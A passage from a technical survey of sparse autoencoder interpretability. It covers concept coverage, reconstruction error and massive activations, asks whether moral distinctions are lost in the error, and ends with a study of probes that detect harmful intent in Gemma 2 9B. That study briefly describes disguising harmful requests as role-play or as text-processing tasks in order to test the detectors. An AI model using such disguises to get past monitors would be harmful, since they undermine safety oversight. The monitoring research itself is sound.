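Templeton and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count which concepts a dictionary covers. Their three dictionaries, all trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, had these sizes:

| Features | Dead | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones. Templeton and colleagues also used the 10-million-token rule for dead features, so a working feature for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have a 90% chance of not firing in the sample and being counted as dead. Most dead features are probably useless, but this rule can't distinguish them from working features for very rare concepts.

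*Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for a concept by giving the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording which features were active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each of the five strongest features fires on. A person judged whether an explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the feature detects. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count, while "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

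Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, which has eleven features for San Francisco, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Not all of the remaining 40% are coverage gaps in the strict sense. The method covers the fourth check poorly, since it relies on written explanations, and it skips the second and third. A borough's feature could have been the sixth strongest, or Sonnet could have described it as "districts of south London". Templeton and colleagues also point out that features can specify a concept jointly. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would together pick out New York City. They also didn't train probes for the boroughs. The model can list the boroughs, so it stores their names somewhere, but the middle layer may not hold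 each one in a form that a probe could read. The 60% is best read as the share of boroughs with a dedicated and correctly labelled feature.

### Frequency and the chance of a feature

Templeton and colleagues studied what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated how often each concept occurs by counting its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. These counts are rough because, for example, a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

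Names that occurred often almost always had a feature, and rare names mostly did not. In between, the chance of having a feature rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of the name's frequency. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of working features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, and the categories had similar thresholds.

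*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a sparse autoencoder needs around a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The rule can give a rough estimate of how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for a moral concept. One example is "supererogation", the philosophers' word for doing more good than duty requires, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. It suits the curve because it is a single word with few other meanings. The table shows the dictionary size needed for a 50% chance of having a feature for it, assuming the word occurs once in 100 million tokens, which is a guess. The sizes are calculated with 65% of features dead, as in the largest Claude dictionary, and with 7% dead, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reached with a better training recipe.

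| The word occurs once in | Working features needed | Dictionary size, 65% dead | Dictionary size, 7% dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 10 million | 29 million | 11 million |
| 100 million tokens | 100 million | 286 million | 108 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 1.1 billion |

If the guessed frequency of supererogation is right, a dictionary would need roughly eight times as many working features as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet to have a feature for it. If the guess is off by a factor of ten, this estimate is too.

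The computation needed to train an SAE grows faster than its number of features. Templeton and colleagues note that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. They also say that computation scales with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. A concept ten times rarer would then need about ten times as many features and ten times as much text, and so about a hundred times as much computation.

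Rare features are hard to learn partly because training gives them small corrections. Training adjusts a feature's decoder direction according to the average error over many tokens, so if a feature fires on a share ρ of tokens, its correction is scaled by ρ, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens gets corrections 10,000 times weaker than one that fires once in 10,000. The paper proposes a training method that divides out ρ. This could speed up the learning of rare features, but the dictionary would still need a place for each of them.

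Two cautions apply to any estimate of this kind. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own training text, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the model's training text or in the SAE's is what matters. They also chose concepts with single-word names. People describe supererogatory acts far more often than they use the word, for instance in stories about an off-duty firefighter who runs into a burning house.

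### Why more features may not mean more concepts

The rule of thumb assumes that a larger dictionary adds features for new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this assumption fails. In their model, concept *i* occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ features, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on tokens where it is present. Training divides *N* features among the concepts to minimise

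$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every concept is either present or absent, one feature per concept is enough, and additional features for it add nothing. The best dictionary of *N* features then covers the *N* most frequent concepts, which matches what Templeton and colleagues found.

Some concepts may vary continuously, and a model could store these as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. They trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as more features divided the circle into shorter arcs. A model might store degrees of blame in a similar way, though nobody seems to have checked.

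To see the consequences, they assumed that frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, so that a small β means extra features keep helping a little for a very long time. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with a feature grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

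With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many concepts.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's features and leave many other concepts without one. In one simulation, only the most frequent concept was a manifold, all the others were either present or absent, and α was 0.5. With β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features all went to the manifold.

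A calculation with β = 0.05 reproduces this result. If frequencies are scaled so that the most common concept has frequency 1, adding the *n*-th feature to that concept's manifold lowers the loss by about $\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)}$. For the 97-millionth feature, this is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. A first feature for the 3-millionth most common concept lowers the loss by that concept's frequency, $(3 \times 10^6)^{-1.5}$, which is also about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. A rarer concept, such as a seldom-discussed moral notion, would get its first feature only after the manifold had even more features.

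Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points all had the same strength, such as hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was around 0.05. When the strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension, so such a manifold takes up only a few features. In the bad case, features that share a manifold should point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and in the one dictionary where they inspected these pairs, the close neighbour was always dead. The bad case looks unlikely for Gemma, but neither α nor β is known for any language model.

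Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionaries can miss rare concepts even when they have enough features for all concepts. They built artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The features' frequencies ranged from about once in 16 samples to once in 300,000. They gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct L0.

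All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE did slightly better on moderately frequent features but missed some of the most common ones. Differences in frequency explain only part of the poor recovery, because when every true feature occurred equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them but the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 out of 3,200.

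This test is hard in that it packs 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, but easy in that the dictionary has as many features as there are concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) recommends testing SAEs of 4,096 features on artificial data with 16,384 true features, on the grounds that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the unknown number of true features.

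### Rare words and rare distinctions

"Consent" is a common word, so a dictionary of modest size could easily have a feature for it. It may still lack one for the difference between valid and coerced consent. Even if that difference comes up often in the text, it may have little effect on the loss, which depends on how strongly a concept shows up in the activation vectors as well as on how often.

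Under an L1 penalty, if a feature's direction is present on a token at a strength *a* above the firing threshold of $\lambda/2$, having that feature lowers the loss on the token by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. The total benefit is this reduction multiplied by the direction's frequency. The frequencies and strengths below are invented, and λ is 5, as in the Claude dictionaries.

| | Present on | Strength *a* | Benefit per token | Benefit per billion tokens |
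|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consent" as a topic | 1 token in 100,000 | 10 | 56.25 | 562,500 |
| Coerced, not valid | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.25 | 250 |

The distinction occurs a tenth as often as the topic, but a feature for it provides only 1/2,250 of the benefit. That equals the benefit of a feature for a concept of strength 10 that occurs once in 225 million tokens. If the concepts in the frequency study typically had strength 10, a dictionary would need about 225 million working features to have an even chance of containing one for the distinction. If the distinction's strength were 2.5 or less, the feature would have no benefit, and no dictionary of any size would learn it at this penalty.

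How often people write "coerced" or "under duress" is therefore weak evidence of whether a dictionary has a feature for the distinction. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs don't follow this exact formula, but they are also less likely to learn a feature for a weak direction, because it would remove little error and take a place that a stronger feature could use.

Other features may cover part of the distinction. Consider three invented sentences in which someone agrees to something:

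- "He signed the deed after she put a knife on the table."
- "She agreed to the operation, which the surgeon had called a routine check-up."
- "The intern said yes to dinner with the man who would decide on her contract."

Threats and deception are common topics, so features for them could flag the deed and the operation, and a *k*-sparse probe might find that a few features cover these cases. No common topic identifies the dinner. Whether that agreement was free depends on the relation between the two people. A test set made up mostly of threats would therefore make coverage look better than it is. Including agreements of each kind would fix this, if each is paired with a free one that differs by a few words, such as an intern going to dinner with a man from another company.

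### Training on specialised text

If a concept is too rare in general text, researchers can train on text in which it is common. This has worked for at least one safety-related concept, refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that dictionaries trained on web text could not represent a chat model's refusal direction with a few features, and that training on chat text fixed this.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples or 50 million tokens. They used layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models and compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity. A linear map from the activations also predicted less of the remaining error, so the SAEs probably missed fewer linear features. The features they list include ones for infectious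 mononucleosis and taste sensations. Their list for a Gemma Scope dictionary on the same kind of text includes a feature for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

These examples illustrate the difference but don't measure it, because the authors chose them. O'Neill and colleagues argue that narrow training also reduces splitting and absorption, but they note that the standard absorption test uses first letters and doesn't work for medical concepts.

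Training from scratch on narrow text gives up the general dictionary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep it. They freeze a trained SAE, run it on specialised text, and train a second, small SAE of 1,024 features to rebuild only the error that the first one leaves. In use, they add the two outputs together. On the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of variance explained changed as follows:

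| Specialised text | General SAE alone | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

Each second SAE added about five active features per token on its own kind of text. On general text, explained variance was 0.717 to 0.719, compared with 0.719 before. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on United Nations debates gave a higher explained variance on the debates (0.850) but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. Adding 1,024 new features to the old dictionary and training only those gave the same 0.774 on debates as the second SAE, with slightly more active features and a slight loss on general text.

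A useful side effect of freezing the first SAE is that its general "harm" feature, if it has one, keeps firing on exactly the same sentences, so the new features can't absorb any of its cases. It is less clear whether the new features would represent moral concepts. Debates at the United Nations contain many claims about injustice, but also many procedural phrases, which may account for much of the first SAE's error.

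A third approach is to find the specialised text automatically. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Muhamed, Diab and Smith started from a small seed of examples, searched a large general corpus for similar passages, and fine-tuned an existing SAE on what they found. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of training text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially on physics text in a different format from the seed. The resulting features covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers than features fine-tuned on general text did. The method gave similar results on toxic text, which is the closest these studies came to moral material.

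They then used the spurious correlation test to check whether the extra features were useful, switching off features to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender. In its training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses), which was 24.4% without any correction.

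| Dictionary | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 78.8% |

On this text, 908 features of the specialised SAE were active above a small threshold, against 602 for the general one. The gain was largest where the general dictionary was most incomplete, as one would expect if missing features were the cause. The gain nearly disappeared at full size once the researchers retrained the classifier. They also used the balanced test labels to choose which features to switch off, so these scores are closer to a best case than to what a user without labels would get.

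Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of *N* examples, and a rare example hardly affects an average. They replaced it with a tilted loss, where *t* sets how much the worst examples count:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\, \mathcal{L}_i} \right)$$

If 99 sentences in a batch of 100 have a loss of 1 and a sentence about coerced consent has a loss of 5, the average loss is 1.04. The tilted loss is 1.43 at *t* = 1 and 4.54 at *t* = 10, so at *t* = 10 training would mostly reduce the loss on that one sentence. In their experiments, tilting gave features that fired more broadly and covered more rare tokens, but gave less precise control over individual concepts. The text with the highest loss may also be uninteresting, such as a garbled table.

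Specialised text makes a concept more frequent but not stronger. In a corpus of court rulings on contracts and medical consent, the coerced cases might make up 1 token in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, which would multiply any benefit of having a feature for coercion by a thousand. But if the direction has a strength of 2 and the sparsity penalty λ is 5, the benefit is still zero, and the researcher would also have to lower λ.

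The choice of seed matters more for consent than for physics. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a poor seed can pass its biases on to the SAE. A seed of robbery and blackmail cases would retrieve more examples of threats, and the fine-tuned dictionary could end up with several features for extortion and none for the intern's case.

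## What the reconstruction error contains

If the model stores a concept that the dictionary's features can't rebuild, that part of the activation vector ends up in the reconstruction error, which researchers call the SAE's "dark matter". According to Shi and colleagues, the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A weak distinction, such as the one between valid and coerced consent, would make up a tiny part of the unexplained variance.

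### How researchers score the error

One common score is variance explained, which is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained.

Another, loss recovered, compares the rise in the model's loss when the rebuilt vectors replace the original ones with the rise when zeros replace them:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

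If a model's loss is 2.5 with its original activation vectors, 2.6 with the dictionary's reconstructions and 12.5 with the vectors replaced by zeros, the dictionary recovers 99% of the loss. Some researchers replace the vectors with their average instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 7.5, the same dictionary would score 98%, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

A small rise in loss can also be equivalent to a large cut in training computation. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a 16-million-feature dictionary into GPT-4 made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

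Both scores are averages over all tokens. Suppose the difference between "unfair" and "unfortunate" matters for predicting 1 token in 10,000, and omitting it from the reconstruction raises the loss on that token by 2. The average loss would rise by only 0.0002, which would be hard to notice next to a rise of 0.1 from everything else.

### A distinction with 0.1% of the variance

Suppose we have 1,000 invented sentences, half describing something unfair ("The clerk lost her form on purpose") and half describing something unfortunate ("The clerk lost her form by accident"). Their activation vectors have a total variance of 1,000, and only one direction separates the two groups, with a value of +1 for unfair and −1 for unfortunate. This direction has a variance of 1, or 0.1% of the total.

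| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error along the separating direction | 0 | 1 |
| Squared error everywhere else | 100 | 99 |
| Variance explained | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy of a probe trained on the rebuilt vectors | 100% | 50% |

Dictionary B has lost the distinction completely but has the same score as A. Even if B had been no better than A elsewhere, its score would have been 89.9%. The effect would be much smaller still on general text, because few sentences involve this distinction.

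Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that, for any strength of the penalty on a probe's weights, there are two reconstructions with exactly the same squared error and L0, each of which preserves a readout that the other distorts.

He also compares what it costs to leave out a direction with variance *v*, for the simpler case of a reconstruction that may keep only a fixed number of directions. Squared error charges *v*. If the aim is to preserve what a linear probe can read, with a penalty μ on the probe's weights, the charge is

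$$\left(\frac{v}{v+\mu}\right)^2$$

With μ = 0.01, leaving out the unfairness direction adds 0.98 to the error, and leaving out a direction with 100 times its variance adds 0.9998. Both directions are easy to read, so losing either one matters about equally to someone who wants to read them. Under squared error, leaving out the higher-variance direction adds 100 times as much.

Deshpande trained SAEs with an extra term that rewards preserving linear readouts. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the average distortion of readouts by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of runs, with slightly better reconstruction, but some readouts got worse. On another model, Pythia, probes limited to a few features did no better with the extra term than without it, so the reconstructed vector can preserve a distinction that has no clear feature.

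### Linear and nonlinear error

Most research on the error goes back to Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text. If the error were unstructured noise, the activation vector would say little about it. They tested this with two regressions, fitted on 150,000 of the vectors and scored on the rest:

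- One predicts the whole error vector from the activation vector with a linear map.
- The other predicts only the error's squared length, again as a linear function of the activation vector.

In the reported results, about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (length) were predictable, though individual dictionaries ranged from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for the squared length. The SAEs' tendency to rebuild vectors slightly too short doesn't explain this. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation vector, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

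The linear error is the part of the error that the linear map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. Dictionary B never reconstructs the unfairness direction, so its error along that direction is the activation's value there, which a linear map can predict exactly. A distinction that a dictionary leaves out entirely should therefore appear in the linear error. If a feature fires on some unfair sentences but not others, the error depends on whether the feature fired, and part of it becomes nonlinear.

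The "about half" figure is an average over the coordinates of the error vector, and Shi and colleagues point out that it weights all coordinates equally, however large their error. Suppose the error has two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1, and the map predicts 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The average is 50%, but the map has predicted 82% of the total variance. A predictable piece of the error is also not necessarily an interpretable feature.

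### What the nonlinear error holds

Engels and colleagues explain the error with a model in which each activation vector is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. The error then comes from features that the dictionary hasn't learned, the dense component, and mistakes the SAE makes when it rebuilds the features it has learned. They hypothesize that the nonlinear error comes mostly from those mistakes.

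This model also explains why the error's length is so predictable. Suppose the dictionary misses two features at right angles, which always have strengths 3 and 2 when present. A linear probe whose weights are 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second outputs 9 + 4 = 13 when both are present, which is the squared length of what is missing. It is also correct when only one is present. So if the error consists of unlearned features, a linear probe should predict its squared length well. Engels and colleagues used this and two other tests to compare the linear and nonlinear error.

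Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was clearly harder to predict than that of the linear error. New SAEs were then trained on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE, for which the two parts were about the same size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Adding either part back to the reconstructed vectors reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

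The first two results suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but the gap of 59 to 54 is small and doesn't suggest that it contains none. The last result means that the nonlinear error is relevant to the model.

They also checked the split on vectors whose composition they controlled, using an SAE's reconstructions as stand-ins for activations and adding noise before or after a second pass through the SAE. Noise added before the pass simulated the dense component, and noise added after it simulated the SAE's mistakes. The estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. The method didn't work when they built the vectors from random directions instead, so it depends on the stand-ins resembling real activations.

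O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on medical text, and these left less linear error than general dictionaries. This suggests that part of the linear error consists of features that a general dictionary has no room for. Nobody seems to have tried the same with text about injustice.

### How the error changes with dictionary size

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained at an L0 of about 60. With *F* features, the fit is $0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$, which gives these values:

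| Dictionary size | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 19.0% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 18.6% |

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better because their linear error was lower. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, and fell somewhat in other layers. The fitted curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain in a dictionary of any size. Engels and colleagues attribute this remaining error to the dense component.

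Shi and colleagues warn that the 18.6% is extrapolated from the sizes researchers have trained and is not a proven limit. It also applies only to this kind of SAE at this level of sparsity. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best active features, the unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

Larger dictionaries also mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error on that token well. If a dictionary of 16,000 features poorly reconstructs activations on descriptions of subtle unfairness, a dictionary of a million probably will too, though its error should be smaller.

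### Massive activations can inflate the score

In many language models, a few coordinates have extremely large values, called massive activations, at a few tokens, often including the first one. Early layers produce them, and they are linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention from the rest of the text. They carry little information about the text's meaning.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations can dominate variance explained. In the middle layers of the models studied, the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, carried about 70 to 99.9% of the variance. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so they score high on variance explained regardless of how well they reconstruct the rest.

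Delisle and Tan call the variance outside this direction the content variance. If the direction carries a share *w* of all variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then

$$\text{content variance unexplained} \approx \frac{\text{total variance unexplained}}{1-w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 0.99888, so the true error on the content is about 890 times the reported error. Their dictionaries for this model explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The table shows seven of the nine models for which they report this comparison. All used 64 active features per token.

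| Model | Variance on the main direction | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained | The same, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
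| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% |

Their fix, which they call a bypass, is simple:

1. Find the main direction from a sample of activation vectors.
2. Subtract each vector's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left.
3. Before putting the rebuilt vector back into the model, add the removed component again.

The bypass helps because a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the main direction at tokens with massive activations, leaving almost none for the content. Only 1 to 3% of tokens have these activations, but the bypass also reduced the error on ordinary tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the rise in the model's loss by 44%. For most other models the gains were small, and between 11 and 28% of the content variance was still missing. When 20 features were used to classify sentiment, news topics and emotions, the bypass changed average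 accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

The same direction misleads researchers who look for important features by switching each one off and measuring the damage. When Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features failed to reappear in the five most affected models. A search for the features behind a moral judgment could easily return these artifacts. With the bypass, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared across all the models that had this problem.

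Only some published dictionaries have the inflated score. Delisle and Tan found that the content error was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. They attribute this partly to how the developers normalize activations. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and left out the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations probably don't explain their results. The ratio was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2. It was about 99 in the Qwen Scope dictionaries before Delisle and Tan removed the tokens with extreme values.

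If the direction for a moral distinction carries 0.1% of the content variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, it carries about a millionth of the total variance. A dictionary could therefore explain 99.96% of the total variance without keeping that direction.

### The argument that ethical distinctions lie in the error

These findings make it plausible that a dictionary with a good score leaves out distinctions that matter morally. The argument has four premises:

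1. The model represents the distinction, so a linear probe can read it from the activation vectors.
2. The distinction carries little of the variance.
3. Training leaves such directions out, because a feature for one of them would remove little error.
4. The model uses the distinction, for example when someone asks it whether the clerk treated the woman unfairly.

If all four are true, a researcher who inspects only the features would miss part of how the model makes moral judgments.

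Both premises can be tested for any given distinction, and the first is easy to test. For the second, nobody seems to have published the share of variance for distinctions like the one between unfair and unfortunate. I guess it is small, since two sentences about the same event have most of their content in common.

The third premise is too strong, because a direction can have low variance by being either rare or weak. A direction that appears on 1 token in 1,000 at a strength of 10 has a variance of about 0.1, and so does one with a value of +0.32 or −0.32 on every token. As with coerced consent, an L1 penalty can leave a weak direction without a feature however common it is, while a strong but rare one can get a feature if the dictionary is large enough. The argument therefore works better for distinctions that shift the activation vector slightly than for those that are merely rare.

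A researcher can measure how much of a distinction is in the error. Each activation vector *x* is the sum of the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ and the error *e*, so for a probe direction *p*,

$$p \cdot x = p \cdot \hat{x} + p \cdot e$$

Suppose the activations for unfair and unfortunate sentences differ by 2 on average along the probe's direction, and the rebuilt vectors differ by 0.5. Then 75% of that difference is in the reconstruction error. The rebuilt vectors might still carry the distinction in another direction, so this doesn't show that the dictionary lost it. Training a new probe on the rebuilt vectors would settle this, and researchers have made that comparison for harmful intent.

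The fourth premise, that the model uses the information a probe finds in the error, has the least support. A probe can read properties that the model ignores, and the arithmetic above doesn't rule that out. The evidence that the error matters to the model is mostly about the error as a whole, such as the finding that restoring each part of it reduces the loss in proportion to that part's size. This evidence doesn't single out any one direction in the error.

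Some evidence suggests that small components can have large effects. Shi and colleagues describe a report in which researchers split concept vectors into a component built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and a remainder. The sensitive component held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced it with another concept's sensitive component, that concept appeared in the model's top five outputs 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The report is self-published, concerns models that outsiders can't inspect, and has no known replication. It also didn't test whether an SAE loses the small component. By contrast, in Deshpande's results, the SAEs that preserved more linear readouts did worse at completing sentences about Mary and John, so the model can't always use a vector that is readable.

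Researchers could test the premise that the model uses the unfairness direction by replacing the activation vectors with the rebuilt ones, adding back only the part of the error along that direction, and asking the model which events were unfair. The premise holds if the model's answers return to what they were with the original vectors, and adding back a random piece of the error of the same size doesn't have this effect.

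Some of the reconstruction error may be just noise. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which researchers trained SAEs on random Gaussian data, and larger dictionaries barely reduced the error. Similar unstructured variation could put a floor under the error of real SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a proof that sparse codes do badly on variation spread evenly over many directions. With *K* active features and *k* directions, a TopK code captures at most about *K* log *k* / *k* of that variation. For 40 active features and 2,304 directions (the length of a Gemma 2 2B activation vector), that is about 13%.

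If a probe trained on the reconstruction error can sort new sentences into unfair and unfortunate, then the error isn't only noise. It contains something related to the distinction, although that could be a topic or a word that happens to go with it. Dense structure can also be meaningful. A model might represent how blameworthy an act is through small changes along hundreds of directions, and an SAE of any size would then be the wrong tool for finding it.

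The two sentences about the clerk differ only in "on purpose" and "by accident", so their activation vectors are nearly the same. Suppose each vector is at a squared distance of 1,000 from the average, and the squared distance between the two is 20. A dictionary that explains 90% of the variance leaves a squared error of 100 on each vector, five times the squared distance between them. If the same features fire at the same strengths on both sentences, the two reconstructed vectors are identical and the whole difference is in the error.

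A dictionary may capture little of the difference between paired moral sentences because the sentences are so similar, not because they concern morality. The same could happen with two sentences that differ only in "on Monday" and "on Tuesday". Comparing moral pairs with other pairs whose activation vectors are equally far apart would help separate these explanations. If the dictionary captures 30% of the difference for moral pairs, it handles moral distinctions as well as dates if it also captures 30% for date pairs, but worse if it captures 70% for them.

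This objection weakens the claim that SAEs are especially bad at capturing moral concepts, but the problem remains for anyone using one to study moral judgment. Adding "on purpose" to a sentence about a clerk losing a woman's form changes the sentence only slightly, but it determines whether the clerk wronged her. An SAE that misses small changes in general will miss this one too.

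## Harmful intent as a test case

In informal research notes published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent, meaning that a user wants a language model's help in causing harm. The tests included requests that looked unlike any in the training data.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well. A linear probe on the activations can use thousands of numbers, so it can pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless training prompts. A probe limited to a few interpretable features is less able to do this, so it should generalize better to new kinds of prompt.

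### The experiment

The researchers read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a mid-sized Google model. They labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, so a harmful request was labelled "harmful" even if it was disguised well enough that the model answered it. A probe that only predicted refusals would therefore do poorly.

The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set 1,014. Both combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a publicly available safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including a benchmark of prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

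The researchers also made the prompts harder in two ways. They hid some harmful requests inside disguises such as a role-play, with four disguises in training and two different ones in the out-of-distribution set. They also kept the text of some harmful requests but changed what the user was asking for, so a detector that reacts to alarming words would fail on these. In training, the user asked how many words the text contained, or listed it among other instructions and told the model to ignore it. In the out-of-distribution set, the user asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words.

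They took their SAEs from Gemma Scope and also fine-tuned a copy on chat data, because the originals had not been trained on the model's own replies.

### Results

The linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution.

The best single SAE feature did much worse than the linear probe and couldn't fit even the training set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data improved the result significantly, in some cases bringing it close to the probe's.

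The gap shrank when the probes used more features. The researchers write in their summary that about 20 features were needed to fit the training set, but in their results section they write that five or more largely closed the gap, possibly because they used different standards of fit. These probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training sources and clearly worse out of distribution, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Fine-tuning the SAE closed only about half of the remaining gap.

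They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activation vectors. The table shows how much AUROC it lost compared with the probe on the original vectors.

| SAE | Training set | New prompts, same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

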